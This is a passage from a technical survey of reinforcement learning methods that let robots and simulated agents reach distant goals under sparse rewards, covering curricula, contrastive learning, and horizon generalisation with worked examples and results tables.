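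They then tested goals in all directions at distances from 0.5 to 5 metres. The robot almost never fell or dropped the box, and it succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Success meant leaving the box within 15 centimetres and 30 degrees of the goal. If the distances were evenly spaced, about 31 per cent of the goals were nearer than 1.9 metres. Even if the robot succeeded on all of those, it must have succeeded on at least about 83 per cent of the rest. So it reached goals farther than any it had seen, some of them more than twice as far.

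The planner's goal input helps to explain this. It consists of the direction to the goal, the rotation still needed, and the distance, capped at one metre. The distance input is therefore the same for a goal five metres away as for one 1.5 metres away, and it changes only within the last metre. The input also leaves out the robot's position on the floor, so the robot can repeat the same stretch of walking, replanning about once a second. In this design, FAR states give the network similar inputs to CLOSE ones, so fine-tuning on short trips also trains it for long ones.

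Fine-tuning with PPO reduced the planner's errors on the same grid and raised its success at lifting the box from 78 to 90 per cent. But fine-tuning could not make up for poor pretraining. On the demonstrated task, a planner pretrained without reference motions improved only from 32 to 67 per cent success, while the one that pretrained with them, and then learned to work without them, reached about 99 per cent. The tests also took place on an open floor. If a wall stood between the robot and its goal, the direction to the goal would point into the wall, and none of the demonstrated trips would show the way around it.

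## Curricula that start with near goals and move outward

Fine-tuning can erase what an agent learned in pretraining, because the agent learns to explore in one stage and to earn the reward in another. With a curriculum, the agent trains in a single stage, from random weights and on the real sparse reward throughout. It begins with goals or starting states that make success likely and moves to harder ones as it improves. Each goal it masters takes it farther out, and its random exploration then starts from there, so a partly trained policy can reach goals that an untrained one never would.

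### Ten rings, worked by hand

Suppose an ant on open ground, like the one in *K-Myriad*, chooses twelve actions a second in episodes of 600 steps, or 50 seconds. Its reward is sparse, and its policy observes the direction and distance of the goal. At first all goals lie on a ring 1 metre from the start. When the ant reaches 80 per cent of them, the designer adds a ring at 2 metres, and so on up to 10 metres.

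The random walker from the earlier example, which moves 0.1 metres forwards or backwards at each step, can serve as a model of the ant's untrained movements. It gets 1 metre from the start in 68 per cent of episodes, but gets 10 metres away in only about one in 22,000. The standard training budget in *K-Myriad* was about 16,700 episodes, so an ant that trained only on the outer ring would probably succeed once or not at all.

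Now suppose the ant has mastered the 9-metre ring, walks at 0.4 metres a second and gets a goal at 10 metres. It walks the 9 metres as before, which takes 22.5 seconds, or 270 steps at twelve a second, and works 80 per cent of the time. That leaves 330 steps to cover one more metre by chance, and the walker manages this 58 per cent of the time. The ant therefore succeeds in 0.80 × 0.58, or 47 per cent, of its first attempts at the new ring. Larger jumps do worse:

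| Last ring mastered | Metres left to chance | Success at 10 metres | Successes in 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 metres | 1 | 47% | 140 |
| 8 metres | 2 | 23% | 70 |
| 5 metres | 5 | 1.5% | 4 |
| none | 10 | 0.0045% | 0.01 |

When the goal moves out one metre at a time, the ant's chance of reaching the next ring falls only slightly, from 54 per cent at the second ring to 47 per cent at the tenth. The walk it has already learned covers all but the final metre, and the chance drops a little because a longer walk leaves fewer spare steps. Even if the designer spreads the episodes evenly over all ten rings, so that the ant doesn't forget the inner ones, the newest ring gets 30 of every 300 episodes, and about 14 of those succeed.

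The threshold keeps failures from compounding. An ant that moved on from a ring at a 30 per cent success rate would start the next at about 17 per cent and, if it moved on again without improving, the one after at about 10 per cent.

An ant has to find a spot on a plane rather than a point on a line, which makes the last metre harder than in this calculation. But an ant that can walk would probably keep walking after nine metres instead of moving at random, which makes the last metre easier. De Paola and colleagues did not train an ant this way. Their 56 rounds of data would have allowed five or six rounds per ring, and PPO may need more than that, especially at their low learning rate.

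### Working backwards from the goal

A designer can also keep the goal fixed and move the starting state. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, did this without choosing any of the starting states by hand. Their method needs one example of a state in which the task is complete, and then repeats a cycle:

1. Put the completed state in a list of starts.
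2. Pick a state from the list, place the robot there and let it take 50 random actions. Add every state it passes through to the list. Repeat until the list holds 10,000 states.
3. Draw 200 of these at random, plus 100 that were useful in earlier rounds.
4. Train the policy for a few updates on episodes that begin in those 300 states.
5. Keep the starts from which the policy succeeded between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, discard the rest and return to step 2.

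If the robot always fails from a starting state, its attempts from there contain no reward to learn from, and if it always succeeds, it has little left to learn there. The limits of 10 and 90 per cent on the success rate exclude both kinds of state. Random actions are a better source of new starting states than random changes to the robot's position, because a small change to the joint angles of a seven-jointed arm can put its hand inside a table.

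The researchers tested the method with TRPO on four simulated tasks. A point had to find its way through a G-shaped maze and an ant through a U-shaped one. A seven-jointed arm had to slide a ring down a tight peg, and the same arm had to insert a key, turn it, push it in and turn it back. They compared the method with TRPO trained from starting states drawn uniformly from a wide area around the goal, and measured the success rate over that whole area.

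With uniform starts, the arm succeeded about 10 per cent of the time on the ring task and 2 per cent on the key task. In the ring test, 14 per cent of the starts already had the ring on the peg, so the uniformly trained arm seems to have learned little beyond finishing from there. The reverse curriculum learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts on both tasks. The gain was smaller for the ant, whose maze was a smaller space to cover. Broad starting states restore the gradient on a short chain, but an arm has so many states that few uniformly drawn starts are near the goal.

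Learning was slower when the researchers expanded from all previous starts instead of only those with intermediate success, but it was still better than with uniform starts. So part of the gain comes from moving outward and the rest from selecting starts by their success rate. When they added a penalty for distance from the goal, performance hardly changed on the ring task and got considerably worse on the key task, because a key has to move in ways that do not always bring it closer to its final position.

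### Goals the agent reaches sometimes

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) applies the same 10-to-90 per cent rule to goals, with the starting state fixed. The researchers call goals that meet the rule "goals of intermediate difficulty". A generator network proposes new goals, and a second network, trained on recent goals labelled by whether they met the rule, classifies whether a proposal resembles those that did. Two thirds of the training goals come from the generator and one third from a store of old goals, so that the policy doesn't forget how to reach them.

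If the generator proposed its first goals at random, it would mostly pick places the untrained policy never reaches. It was therefore first trained to propose places that the untrained policy had visited.

A simulated ant on open ground had 500 steps to come within half a metre of a goal in a square extending five metres each way from the start. The generated goals formed a ring around the start that grew as the ant improved. About 20 per cent of them were of intermediate difficulty at any time, but that was enough for the ant to learn faster than with any other method tested. The ant did very badly when goals were drawn uniformly from the square, because most attempts produced no reward. When its reward at each step was minus its distance to the goal, it learned to stand still.

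The experiment shows that, under a sparse reward, the choice of goals can determine whether an ant learns to walk to them. It does not show an ant going much beyond the distances that gave De Paola and colleagues trouble, because the corners of that square are only about seven metres away.

Most goals got at most four attempts, so the band of 10 to 90 per cent meant one, two or three successes out of four, and any lower limit under 25 per cent would have selected the same goals.

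Molchanov, Hausman and colleagues (2018), in *Region Growing Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, moved the starts and the goals outward together, so that one policy would learn to get from any state to any other. They grew a region from a single seed state with random actions and drew both ends of each trip from it. They also adjusted the size σ of the random actions to the policy's success:

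change in σ = 2 × (success rate − 0.7)

At 80 per cent success, σ rises by 0.2 and the region grows faster. At 60 per cent, σ falls by 0.2. Each change is at most 0.5, and σ stays between 0.1 and 1. A two-jointed arm needed small random actions and pushing a cube through a maze needed large ones, but this rule did about as well on both as the best fixed σ for each. Choosing starts and goals uniformly worked badly for the arm but surprisingly well for the cube, although the curriculum still did better. A curriculum helps less when trips between random starts and goals often succeed anyway.

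### When the assumptions fail

A reverse curriculum has to place the agent in chosen states. *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation* (2026) starts each episode at a point between a random start and its goal. These points are close to the goal at first and later anywhere along the way, and the time limit grows in proportion. Moving the goals outward from a fixed start suits a physical robot better, since the robot only needs a new goal.

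Working backwards also requires that random actions can lead from the goal to the starts. If the goal lies at the foot of a ledge, stepping off the ledge is easy, but no random walk from the foot will climb back up, so the agent never practises from the top. Taking starts from demonstrations avoids this problem. Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, found that random walks in small grid worlds often returned to the goal, so they took their starts from 1,000 demonstrations instead, first one step before the end, then two, and so on. *FlashRFCL* (2026), which combines reverse and forward curricula on graphics cards, also assumes that demonstrations are available.

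Srinivasan and colleagues trained with PPO, and their results show a cost as well as a gain. The table gives the millions of steps each method needed to reach 99 per cent success, or 95 per cent on the last two tasks, which have more rooms:

| Task | Average demonstration | PPO | PPO with reverse curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 6 steps | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Put one object next to another | 13 steps | 80.4 | 58.1 |
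| Unlock a door, pick up an object | 20 steps | never | 1.5 |
| Go to an object | 53 steps | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Pick up an object | 54 steps | 76.2 | never |

The curriculum and PPO each solved a task that the other could not. On the larger tasks, the curriculum had about 200 stages, one for each step of the longest demonstration, and the agent had to pass all of them before it trained on the full task. Merging stages did not help much.

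An impossible goal also stalls a curriculum. If the rings in the worked example continued past 20 metres, the ant could never pass the threshold there, and a designer who trained mostly on the newest ring would waste the rest of the run. Selecting goals by success avoids this because goals the agent never reaches drop out. Florensa and colleagues tested this with a point that could move only inside a thin strip of a larger space. They added dimensions until less than one goal in a thousand was feasible. Learning from uniformly drawn goals collapsed, while learning from generated goals kept working fairly well.

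Even when every assumption holds, the region can grow unevenly. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, trained an arm to grasp an object with a reverse curriculum and PPO. The starts it had mastered piled up on one side of the object, and new starts came mostly from the same side. A second run that differed only in its initial weights mastered a different set of starts. The team reduced the problem by training several agents at once and periodically swapping their value networks. Molchanov and colleagues had a similar problem with their cube. The success rate could differ by a factor of two between seed states, because from some seeds the policy could avoid learning the narrow corridor.

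### Legged robots and indoor navigation

Recent robot curricula are mostly simpler than these and raise the difficulty when the robot does well. In *Prepare to Turn* (2026), a four-legged robot gets longer trips and sharper turns when it reaches more than 80 per cent of its goals, and easier ones when it reaches fewer than 20 per cent. In *SGN-CIRL* (2025), a mobile robot begins within three metres of its target and moves on after succeeding in more than 85 per cent of the last 30 episodes. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each version of a task its own pace and returns it to an easier stage after failures, which matters most when the steps are large.

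Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, trained a four-legged robot with PPO to cross cluttered ground and mazes, setting goals farther away as training progressed. In clutter they measured distance in a straight line, and in mazes they counted cells along the only route. The robot gets the goal's position only once, at the start of an episode. In simulation it reached its goal in 99.9 per cent of episodes in clutter and 99.6 per cent in the hardest mazes. The physical robot's longest trip was 56.1 metres.

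They report success by layout difficulty rather than distance, and they did not train a version without the curriculum. The robot also earned rewards for progress and used a separately trained walking controller, so only the navigation policy started from scratch. The result is evidence that the combination works at long range, but it doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, did separate the curriculum from its easy beginning, but for rough terrain instead of distance. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with the same PPO learner and fourteen ways of choosing terrain. An episode succeeded if the robot did not fall and ended a set distance from its start. These are success rates for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour, on mild random terrain and on types of terrain that none of the methods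 trained on:

| Training terrain | Go1, mild | Go1, new types | Barkour, mild | Barkour, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range of difficulty, uniform | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Easy only, never harder | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Harder after success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

On mild terrain, training on easy ground produced all the gain, and moving on to harder ground added nothing measurable. On new types of terrain, the success-driven curriculum clearly did better. On a third robot, Spot, all fourteen methods were within four points of one another on mild terrain. The robots earned a dense reward for following a speed command, so they always had something to learn from. Under a sparse reward, starting on easy ground should matter even more. A study of goal distance would need the same control, an agent that trains on near goals and never moves outward.

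### More goals and less practice on each

Each goal added to a curriculum takes practice away from the others. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues measured this in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), using Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. They defined 512 goals, such as holding three pieces of wood or standing next to a skeleton, and trained agents for a billion steps on random subsets of different sizes.

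PPO's average success fell steadily as the set of goals grew. Larger random subsets are no harder on average, so the likely cause is that PPO learns from each step only about the goal it was pursuing. If practice is divided evenly, each goal gets 20 million steps with 50 goals and about 2 million with 512. The researchers' own method, LEO, uses a network that outputs a value for every goal at once, so every step trains all of them. LEO's performance stopped falling beyond about 150 goals. On the full set of 512, the best agent was a PPO policy that also learned to imitate LEO.

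Practice on any near goal may help more with distant goals in ant mazes than in Craftax. Goals in Craftax require quite different behaviour, whereas an ant uses the same gait to go anywhere, and Matthews and colleagues suspect that learning this gait is the main difficulty in ant mazes.

Some harder goals in Craftax went against the trend. PPO made a stone pickaxe more often when it trained on more goals, even though it practised the pickaxe itself less. The researchers attribute this to the easier goals acting as stepping stones to the harder one. In their set-up, an agent that reaches a goal gets a new one and continues from its current state, so after collecting stone it may next have to make the pickaxe with the stone already in hand. Reaching near goals therefore provides the starting states that a reverse curriculum gets by resetting the simulator.

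All the agents in the main comparison also had a minimal curriculum, in which they practised only goals that had already been reached at least once, on purpose or by accident. Without it, every method did significantly worse on the 512 goals, but the curriculum made little difference in a smaller version of the game with 136 goals.

The smaller version also shows how progress can stall when intermediate goals are missing. After a billion steps, one of the strongest agents could collect one piece of coal on request 98 per cent of the time, and two, three, four and five pieces 93, 86, 76 and 41 per cent of the time. It never managed six, but each extra piece was a small step and the agent was still progressing. The same agent could stand next to iron 95 per cent of the time and make a stone pickaxe, the tool needed to mine iron, 91 per cent of the time, but it never collected a single piece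 of iron. No easier goal in the set required it to have the pickaxe and be next to the iron at the same time.

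## Reaching one distant goal from scratch with contrastive learning

A curriculum stalls when no easier goal leads to the next one, as happened with the iron in Craftax. Contrastive reinforcement learning can reach a distant goal without easier ones. The agent starts from random weights and gets only an observation of the one state it should reach, with no reward or demonstrations. Agents trained this way have learned to reach goals that a random policy never reached in tens of millions of steps, which is the strongest counterexample to the claim that distant goals require pretraining.

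### Telling real futures from shuffled ones

The method scores how strongly an action leads towards a given state. One network turns the current state s and action a into a list of numbers, φ(s,a), and another turns a possible goal g into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The score f(s,a,g) is the inner product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

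To train the two networks, the method draws a state and action from any recorded episode and looks ahead a random number of steps, about 100 on average when γ = 0.99. The state it finds there is a real future. It mixes this with futures taken from other draws, and the networks learn to pick out the real one by minimising

loss = −ln( e^f(s,a,real future) / Σ e^f(s,a,candidate) )

where the sum covers the real future and the shuffled ones. Suppose there are four candidates. Untrained networks score them all about equally, so the fraction is ¼ and the loss is 1.39. If the real future's score rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, the fraction becomes 0.71 and the loss 0.34.

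After training, the score approximates the natural logarithm of how many times more likely a future state is after this action than in general. A score of 0.69 means the state is about twice as likely. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for its goal, with a bonus for keeping its choices random.

When every ant in a batch misses the goal, PPO has no signal to learn from, but contrastive learning can still train on pairs of an earlier and a later state from the same episode. A failed 125-step episode contains 7,750 such pairs.

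However, failed episodes train the networks only on places the agent has been. The score for a goal it has never visited is a guess, and there is no obvious reason for that guess to lead the agent toward the goal. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) write in *A Single Goal is All You Need* that for these reasons their method seems as if it "should be terrible at exploration".

### One hard goal and no easier ones

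Earlier contrastive methods collected data by sending the agent to a range of goals. Liu and colleagues made one change and always sent the agent to the single hard goal. The policy still trained on many goals, because its updates used states from past episodes as goals.

They tested this on three tasks with a simulated robot arm and one in which a point moves through a spiral maze. A policy that acted at random never succeeded in 75 million steps on any of the arm tasks or in 40 million steps in the maze. The contrastive agent's first successes, averaged over five runs, came much earlier:

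| Task | Random policy | First success of the contrastive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | none in 600,000 episodes | episode 3,197 |
| Move a block into another bin | none in 600,000 | episode 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | none in 600,000 | episode 15,895 |
| Get through the spiral maze | none in 400,000 | episode 11,724 |

Luck is unlikely to explain these results. If a random policy succeeded more than once in 200,000 episodes, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 600,000. Even at one success in 200,000, the chance of any success in 3,197 random episodes is less than 2 per cent.

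The arm learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up, all before it had completed the task once. It also practised some movements with no direct use, such as flipping the lid over. Liu and colleagues counted the different positions the object had been in, and the count grew more slowly once the arm succeeded reliably. The agent had reduced its exploration without a schedule for doing so.

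### Against easier goals and dense rewards

The single hard goal also worked considerably better than a human-designed range of easy, medium and hard goals on all four tasks. The agent drew those goals uniformly throughout training, so the experiment shows that a fixed mixture can be worse than the hard goal alone. It does not test a curriculum in which the goals move outward as the agent improves.

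Liu and colleagues also trained four other agents on the single goal. Three used SAC, one with a sparse reward, one with a sparse reward and relabelling of failed episodes, and one with a dense reward. The fourth, RIS, generates its own subgoals halfway to the goal. These agents rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the spiral maze. The failure of relabelling matters most here, because that agent also learned from failed episodes, which was evidently not enough.

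The dense-reward result is less conclusive. The SAC agent's reward rose during training, so the agent was learning something, and the paper notes that earlier methods had solved these tasks with dense rewards. The comparison shows that contrastive learning succeeded sooner under these settings, but it doesn't show that a dense reward cannot work.

Two ablations narrowed down the cause. The first trained the policy on the hard goal alone, as well as collecting data for it, to test whether the agent had specialised in a single route. Performance got worse, so practice on other goals was helping. The second replaced the two separate networks with one that took the state, action and goal together and produced a score, and exploration largely failed. Exploration therefore depended on something about representing states and goals as separate lists of numbers, but the paper did not establish what.

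### Why the agent explores

A later study, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offers an answer. If φ(s,a) matches the average ψ of the states that follow, then the policy's objective is the same as maximising a reward of

ψ(s)·ψ(g)

at every step. The agent therefore does have a dense reward, namely how similar each state's list of numbers is to the goal's, and this reward changes as the networks learn.

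At first the networks represent all states similarly, so every state looks like the goal and the agent goes anywhere. Training then makes the visited states look less like it. Suppose each state's list of numbers, treated as a vector, has length 1 and a component of 0.8 in the goal's direction. That shared component adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it cancels out of the loss and doesn't help separate real futures from shuffled ones. Only the perpendicular component, of length 0.6, can separate them. Training shrinks the shared component, and Bastankhah and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions it falls to zero for visited states. Places the agent hasn't visited still look like the goal, so it heads for them next.

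Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal is a state that actually followed the earlier states on that path. Training then raises the similarity between those states and the goal, so the agent follows the same path again.

The proof assumes that all lists have the same length, but Liu and colleagues didn't fix the lengths, so it doesn't exactly cover their version. The experiments make the explanation more convincing. In a four-room maze, the researchers gave a patch of floor the same list as the goal. The agent kept visiting the patch, often detouring there even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite list, the agent avoided the room and found another way round.

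They also replaced the neural networks with a table that stored 16 numbers for each state. The agent still explored well in the four rooms and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When the table instead held a separate similarity value for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. The agent seems to explore well because it reuses each state's 16 numbers in every comparison involving that state, which fits the failure of the single-network version.

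Aiming at a single goal also mattered. An agent that aimed at a new random goal in each episode never reduced the similarity of visited states to zero, and could get trapped in small areas where the similarity stayed slightly higher.

The agent behaves like R-max, one of the algorithms that can solve the chain of states. But R-max may have to try every state, which is impossible for a robot. With neural networks, the contrastive agent can also rule out the neighbours of a visited state. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by adding a meaningless number, which changed at random at every step, to the observation in one room. The contrastive agent visited 36 per cent of the enlarged set of states, while PPO with the RND novelty bonus visited 91 per cent, much of it by staying in that room.

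In the ordinary maze, though, the PPO agent reached the far corner 90 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for the contrastive agent. A novelty bonus was enough for PPO to learn to reach a distant goal from scratch in a small maze.

It is less clear how the agent behaves when the goal can't be reached. In the tabular version, the agent eventually covered the whole maze and then wandered at random, because no state looked more like the goal than any other. With neural networks, the agent of Liu and colleagues got stuck and left a fair number of places unvisited. Perhaps ruling out neighbouring states, which saves much time, also makes the agent skip places it should have tried. There is no guarantee yet on how many samples the method needs.

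### Old data and a known goal

Liu and colleagues kept the last million steps and used each one about 256 times, so the contrastive agent trained far more on each episode than PPO would. This reuse is part of its advantage over PPO, but SAC reused its data in the same way and still failed.

The PPO version of contrastive learning by Osman and colleagues separates the two factors better, since it also aims at one fixed goal but learns only from fresh data. It averaged 0.81 on the continuous-control tasks, while the off-policy version reached 0.92. On a set of small grid worlds, the PPO version scored 0.995 and the off-policy version 0.70. Reusing old data is therefore not essential to contrastive learning, although it probably helps on the ant tasks.

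A contrastive agent must be given its goal as an observation from the first step, whereas a sparse reward requires only a test for arrival. Providing that observation is easy when the goal is a spot on the ground or a peg in a hole, and harder when someone can recognise success but can't describe it beforehand. The ants in *K-Myriad* probably never received their goal's position, so they faced a harder problem than a contrastive agent does.

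### Deeper networks

The networks in these experiments had only a few layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with much deeper ones, using shortcut connections between layers to keep training stable. Their agents practised on a range of goals, so this is not single-goal training, but they too started from scratch without a dense reward. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal:

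| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, U4 maze | 11 | 286 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid in a U-shaped one. In the U4 maze, where the ant has to start by moving away from its goal, the 4-layer network gave high scores to places a short straight-line distance from the goal, even behind a wall, as a reward for straight-line progress would. The 64-layer network's scores followed the corridor.

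Deeper networks might help by finding better data or by learning more from it. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues had one agent gather data while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the gathering agent used a deep network, but both did badly when it used a shallow one. Depth therefore helped in both ways, but extra capacity could not make up for states the gathering agent had not visited.

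They also tested the ant on start-goal pairs it had never trained on. In a U-shaped maze, the start and goal were at most 3 units apart during training, and the test goals lay up to 6 units away on the other side of the wall. With 4 layers, the ant reached only the nearest test goal, at 4 units. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the farthest goal. This is horizon generalisation, but it is unreliable and covers only a short distance.

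Deeper networks take longer to train. In the humanoid's U-shaped maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024. Extra depth did not help SAC and similar methods, and it made contrastive learning worse in two of three environments when the data were fixed in advance.

### Longer mazes and taller towers

Contrastive learning works less well as the goal gets farther away, even with deep networks. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this to the loss, which pushes apart the representations of different states even when the states are close together. This damages the map needed to reach distant goals.

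Their alternative predicts when the agent will arrive. For each future step t, a network estimates h(t), the chance of arriving at that step if the agent hasn't arrived before. The chance of still being on the way after step t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(0)) · (1 − h(1)) · … · (1 − h(t))

and the policy learns to make the discounted sum of these values small. If h is 0.1 at every step, S falls to 0.35 after ten steps. Failed episodes still count, because an attempt that hasn't arrived after 200 steps shows that the trip takes longer than that.

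With 32 layers, this method beat 64-layer contrastive learning on 7 of 12 tasks. In the ant mazes from U4 upwards, the ant took about 200 of its 1,000 steps to reach the goal and spent the other 800 or so there. The researchers then made the big maze four times as large and trained both methods on a billion steps. Contrastive learning succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time and the new method more than 80 per cent.

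It did worse than contrastive learning on the harder of two tasks in which an arm pushes a cube. The arm rarely touched the cube early on, so even though the method learned from every episode, it had almost no examples of the cube moving.

Another remedy keeps the contrastive loss but breaks the trip into stages. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son et al., 2026) scales each state's vector to length 1, so that states become points on a sphere, and learns a rotation that represents one typical jump forward in time. The planner finds the number of jumps that best connects the current state to the goal. If each jump turned a point by 20 degrees and the goal lay 60 degrees away, the planner would choose three jumps and place two waypoints, at 20 and 40 degrees. The policy heads for the farthest waypoint it seems able to reach, and the planner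 recalculates as the agent moves.

This agent learned from scratch to stack up to eight cubes. Agents that explored using curiosity bonuses never succeeded at this task in a billion steps. Plain contrastive learning matched this agent on a two-cube tower but did worse on taller towers and on tasks that required a gripper. Agents that always used the same number of waypoints made little progress on the eight-cube tower, so the number had to adapt to the task.

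Park and colleagues also repeated the single-goal test with ants, fixing the goal at the most distant spot in each of two mazes. Their agent had the highest success rate in both. Of the five baselines, only plain contrastive learning and L3P, which plans over a graph of landmarks, ever succeeded. The agents received exact states in simulation and needed a lot of practice, which would be difficult on a physical robot.

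## Ants trained on goals within ten metres and tested farther away

Most of the contrastive agents that reached distant goals from scratch had aimed at those goals during training. Horizon generalisation is harder, because the agent practises only on near goals and must then reach distant ones. Myers and colleagues argue that this should be possible and give a way to measure how far it extends. They also tested it on simulated ants that had never trained on a goal more than ten metres away.

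### Heading for a waypoint as if it were the goal

Someone crossing a town takes the same first turn whether they are heading for the far side or for a bridge on the way there. Myers and colleagues call a policy with this property planning-invariant. If s is the current state, g the goal and w a waypoint that a planner picks between them, then

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

so the policy chooses its actions a in the same way for both. The planner picks the w that makes d(s,w) + d(w,g) as small as possible, where d is the temporal distance, so w lies on a shortest route. Adding a planner to such a policy gains nothing, because the policy already acts as if it had one.

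On an open floor, the box-carrying humanoid that Omar and colleagues fine-tuned nearly has this property by design, because its distance input is capped at one metre.

A policy can be planning invariant and still perform badly. For example, a random policy ignores its goal, so it chooses actions the same way whether it is given the goal or a waypoint, and reaches neither reliably.

### From ten steps to twenty to forty

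Suppose the environment is deterministic and a planning-invariant policy takes a shortest route from any starting state to any goal fewer than 10 steps away. Its goal is now 16 steps away.

1. A shortest route to the goal passes through a waypoint 8 steps along.
2. The policy takes the same action for the goal as it would for the waypoint.
3. The waypoint is within 10 steps, so this action is the right one for reaching it. Because the waypoint lies on a shortest route to the goal, the action is right for the goal too.
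4. The agent is now 15 steps from the goal, in a new state. The same reasoning applies there with a new waypoint, and so on until the goal itself is within range.

This works for every goal fewer than 20 steps away, so the policy is optimal up to 20 steps. The same argument then applies with 20 in place of 10. A goal 32 steps away, for example, has a waypoint 16 steps along, which is now within range. The limit therefore rises to 40 steps, then 80, and it keeps doubling in this way from any starting distance c.

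Step 4 needs the theorem's premise that the policy has mastered near goals from every starting state, because after a few steps the agent is no longer where it began. The ants in *K-Myriad* always started from the same spot, so the theorem would not apply to a goal nine metres away even if an ant had mastered every goal within 4.5 metres.

Planning invariance is also necessary to guarantee that a policy optimal for nearby goals will be optimal for farther ones. Myers and colleagues show this by taking a policy that is optimal up to some number of steps and changing its action for one goal a single step farther away. The new policy is still optimal within the original range but takes the wrong action for that goal.

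### Networks that obey the triangle inequality

A policy can get planning invariance from the way it measures distance. Temporal distance is a quasimetric, meaning that it obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the two directions. Suppose a policy always picks the action that leaves it closest to the goal g, as measured by a quasimetric d. If a waypoint w is on a shortest route to g, the distance d(w,g) doesn't depend on what the agent does now. The best action for reaching w is therefore also the best action for reaching g.

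An ordinary network that outputs distances can easily break the triangle inequality. A quasimetric network can't, because it turns each state into a list of numbers and compares the lists with a formula that always obeys it. Myers and colleagues used the metric residual network, which for two short lists x and y calculates

d(x,y) = largest of max(0, xᵢ − yᵢ) + √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and averages the results over several such pairs of lists. The first term depends on direction and the second doesn't. If the foot of a ledge has the list (3, 0) and the top has (0, 0), climbing up costs 3 + 3 = 6 and dropping down costs 0 + 3 = 3.

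The proof is about the true distance, which is the one the best possible policy would achieve. A policy that always minimises the true distance is optimal at every range, so the practical question is whether a distance learned from near pairs behaves the same way. The triangle inequality limits how much the network can overestimate a distance. If A is 4 steps from B and B is 5 steps from C, the network can't put C more than 9 steps from A. But it could still put C only 2 steps from A, for example when a wall separates them and training never compared the two. The training loss has to prevent such underestimates.

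### How much success survives a doubling

Real policies make mistakes, so their success rate falls each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after a doubling. If an ant reaches 80 per cent of goals at 10 metres and 40 per cent at 20, η is 0.5.

They add up success over all distances to get a number called the reach. Take 10 metres as the unit and suppose the ant always succeeds within it, which contributes 1. The stretch from 10 to 20 metres is one unit long, and the ant succeeds there at least a share η of the time, so it contributes at least η. The stretch from 20 to 40 metres is two units long and contributes at least 2η², the next at least 4η³, and so on. Each term is 2η times the one before, so for η below one half

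reach = 1 + η/(1 − 2η)

With η = 0.1 the reach is 1 + 0.1/0.8 = 1.125, barely above the reach of 1 for an ant that fails at every goal beyond 10 metres. When η is 0.5 or more, the terms no longer shrink and the sum has no bound.

| η | Success at 20 m | At 40 m | At 80 m | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.125 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | no bound |
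| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 51% | no bound |

An ant with unbounded reach can still fail often at a given distance. With η = 0.5, it fails on seven of every eight goals at 80 metres.

The formula also assumes η stays the same at every doubling, which is probably optimistic. If a long trip were a series of 10-metre trips, each succeeding 90 per cent of the time, success would be 81 per cent at 20 metres, 66 per cent at 40 and 43 per cent at 80. η would fall from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.66, and the reach would be finite after all.

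### Tests in a small maze

Myers and colleagues began with a maze small enough to store a distance for every pair of cells. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each, and only 14 per cent of the possible start-goal pairs occurred in the same walk. One policy used the average number of steps the walks took between two cells. A second policy first repaired those averages, replacing each distance with the shortest total through any third cell whenever that was shorter, until nothing changed. If the walks averaged 30 steps from A to C but only 4 from A to B and 5 from B to C, the repaired distance from A to C is 9. The second policy kept nearly all of its success on far pairs.

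Myers and colleagues then replaced the table with neural networks that learned distances by contrastive learning. Networks that measured the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers had an η of about 0.5, the threshold at which the reach becomes unbounded. CMD-1, a contrastive method with a quasimetric network, had an η of about 0.8. To measure planning invariance, they also steered each policy towards a waypoint halfway along a shortest route, choosing a new one at every step, and checked how much this helped. The policies that gained least from the waypoints generalised best, except for the random policy, which they did not affect but which often missed even the nearest goals.

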